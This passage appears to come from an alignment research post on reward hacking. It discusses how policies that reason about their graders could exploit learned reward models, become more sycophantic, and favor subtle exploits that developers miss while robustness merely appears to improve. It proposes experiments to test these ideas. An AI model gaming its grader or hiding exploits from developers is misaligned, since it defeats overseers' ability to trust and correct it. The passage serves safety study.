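So far the policy has found exploits by trial and error. A more capable policy might instead work out how its answers are graded and tailor them to that. Gao and colleagues think this could come with abrupt changes that break the trends they found. If so, a smooth decrease in β up to some size would be weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

A policy of this kind would weaken both of the commenter's protections. The first is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy diverges from its starting point. Making an exploit certain takes 13.8 nats of divergence if the starting policy produces it once in a million answers, but only 4.6 nats if that policy already reasons about its grader and tries the exploit once in a hundred. The second is fresh human comparisons, and a policy that also models the people who provide them could favor exploits those people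 would miss.

Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning makes a policy favor its grader over its users by saving checkpoints throughout training, teaching each one that its grader rewards one behavior while its users want another, and seeing which behavior it chooses. If later checkpoints chose the rewarded behavior more often, any flaw in the grader would do more harm as training went on.

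The commenter doubted that exploiting a reward model would change how a policy generalizes. Beigi and colleagues found that a policy became more sycophantic after learning to game coding tasks, which is some evidence that it can. But a policy might also learn to do whatever its grader rewards without exploiting it, even if the grader is perfectly accurate. In that case, the habit would be harmless until the grader changed.

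To exploit a learned reward model, a policy that wants to please its grader still has to discover what the reward model overrates, and often nobody knows this, including the developers. The policy might know that the grader prefers confident answers without knowing which string of gibberish it scores above a good reply. A policy that reasons about its grader would probably be best at finding errors that make sense, such as a preference for answers that look well researched. Reward models tend to share these errors, and larger ones could learn them from their labels, so a larger reward model would not necessarily resist such a policy better.

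More varied training might encourage models to work out what the grader rewards, because it favors strategies that work on many kinds of task. If a developer divides training equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward in about 1% of training, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward throughout.

If a policy trained against many reward models, it would be less likely to learn to exploit the quirks of a single network, like those that Bukharin and colleagues' attacks found, and more likely to learn to exploit errors that the reward models share. The developer would then see fewer bizarre answers and might conclude that the reward models had become robust, while the policy got better at the exploits that are hardest to notice. This is speculation, and it is unclear how reward model size would change the outcome.

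To test whether larger reward models help, researchers could take an early version of a policy and a later one that sides with its grader more, and optimize both against reward models of several sizes. They would measure the results with a strong, independent gold reward. If the later version's gold reward peaked sooner, and the gap between the two versions stayed the same as the reward models grew, scaling trends measured on weaker policies would be a poor guide to stronger ones.
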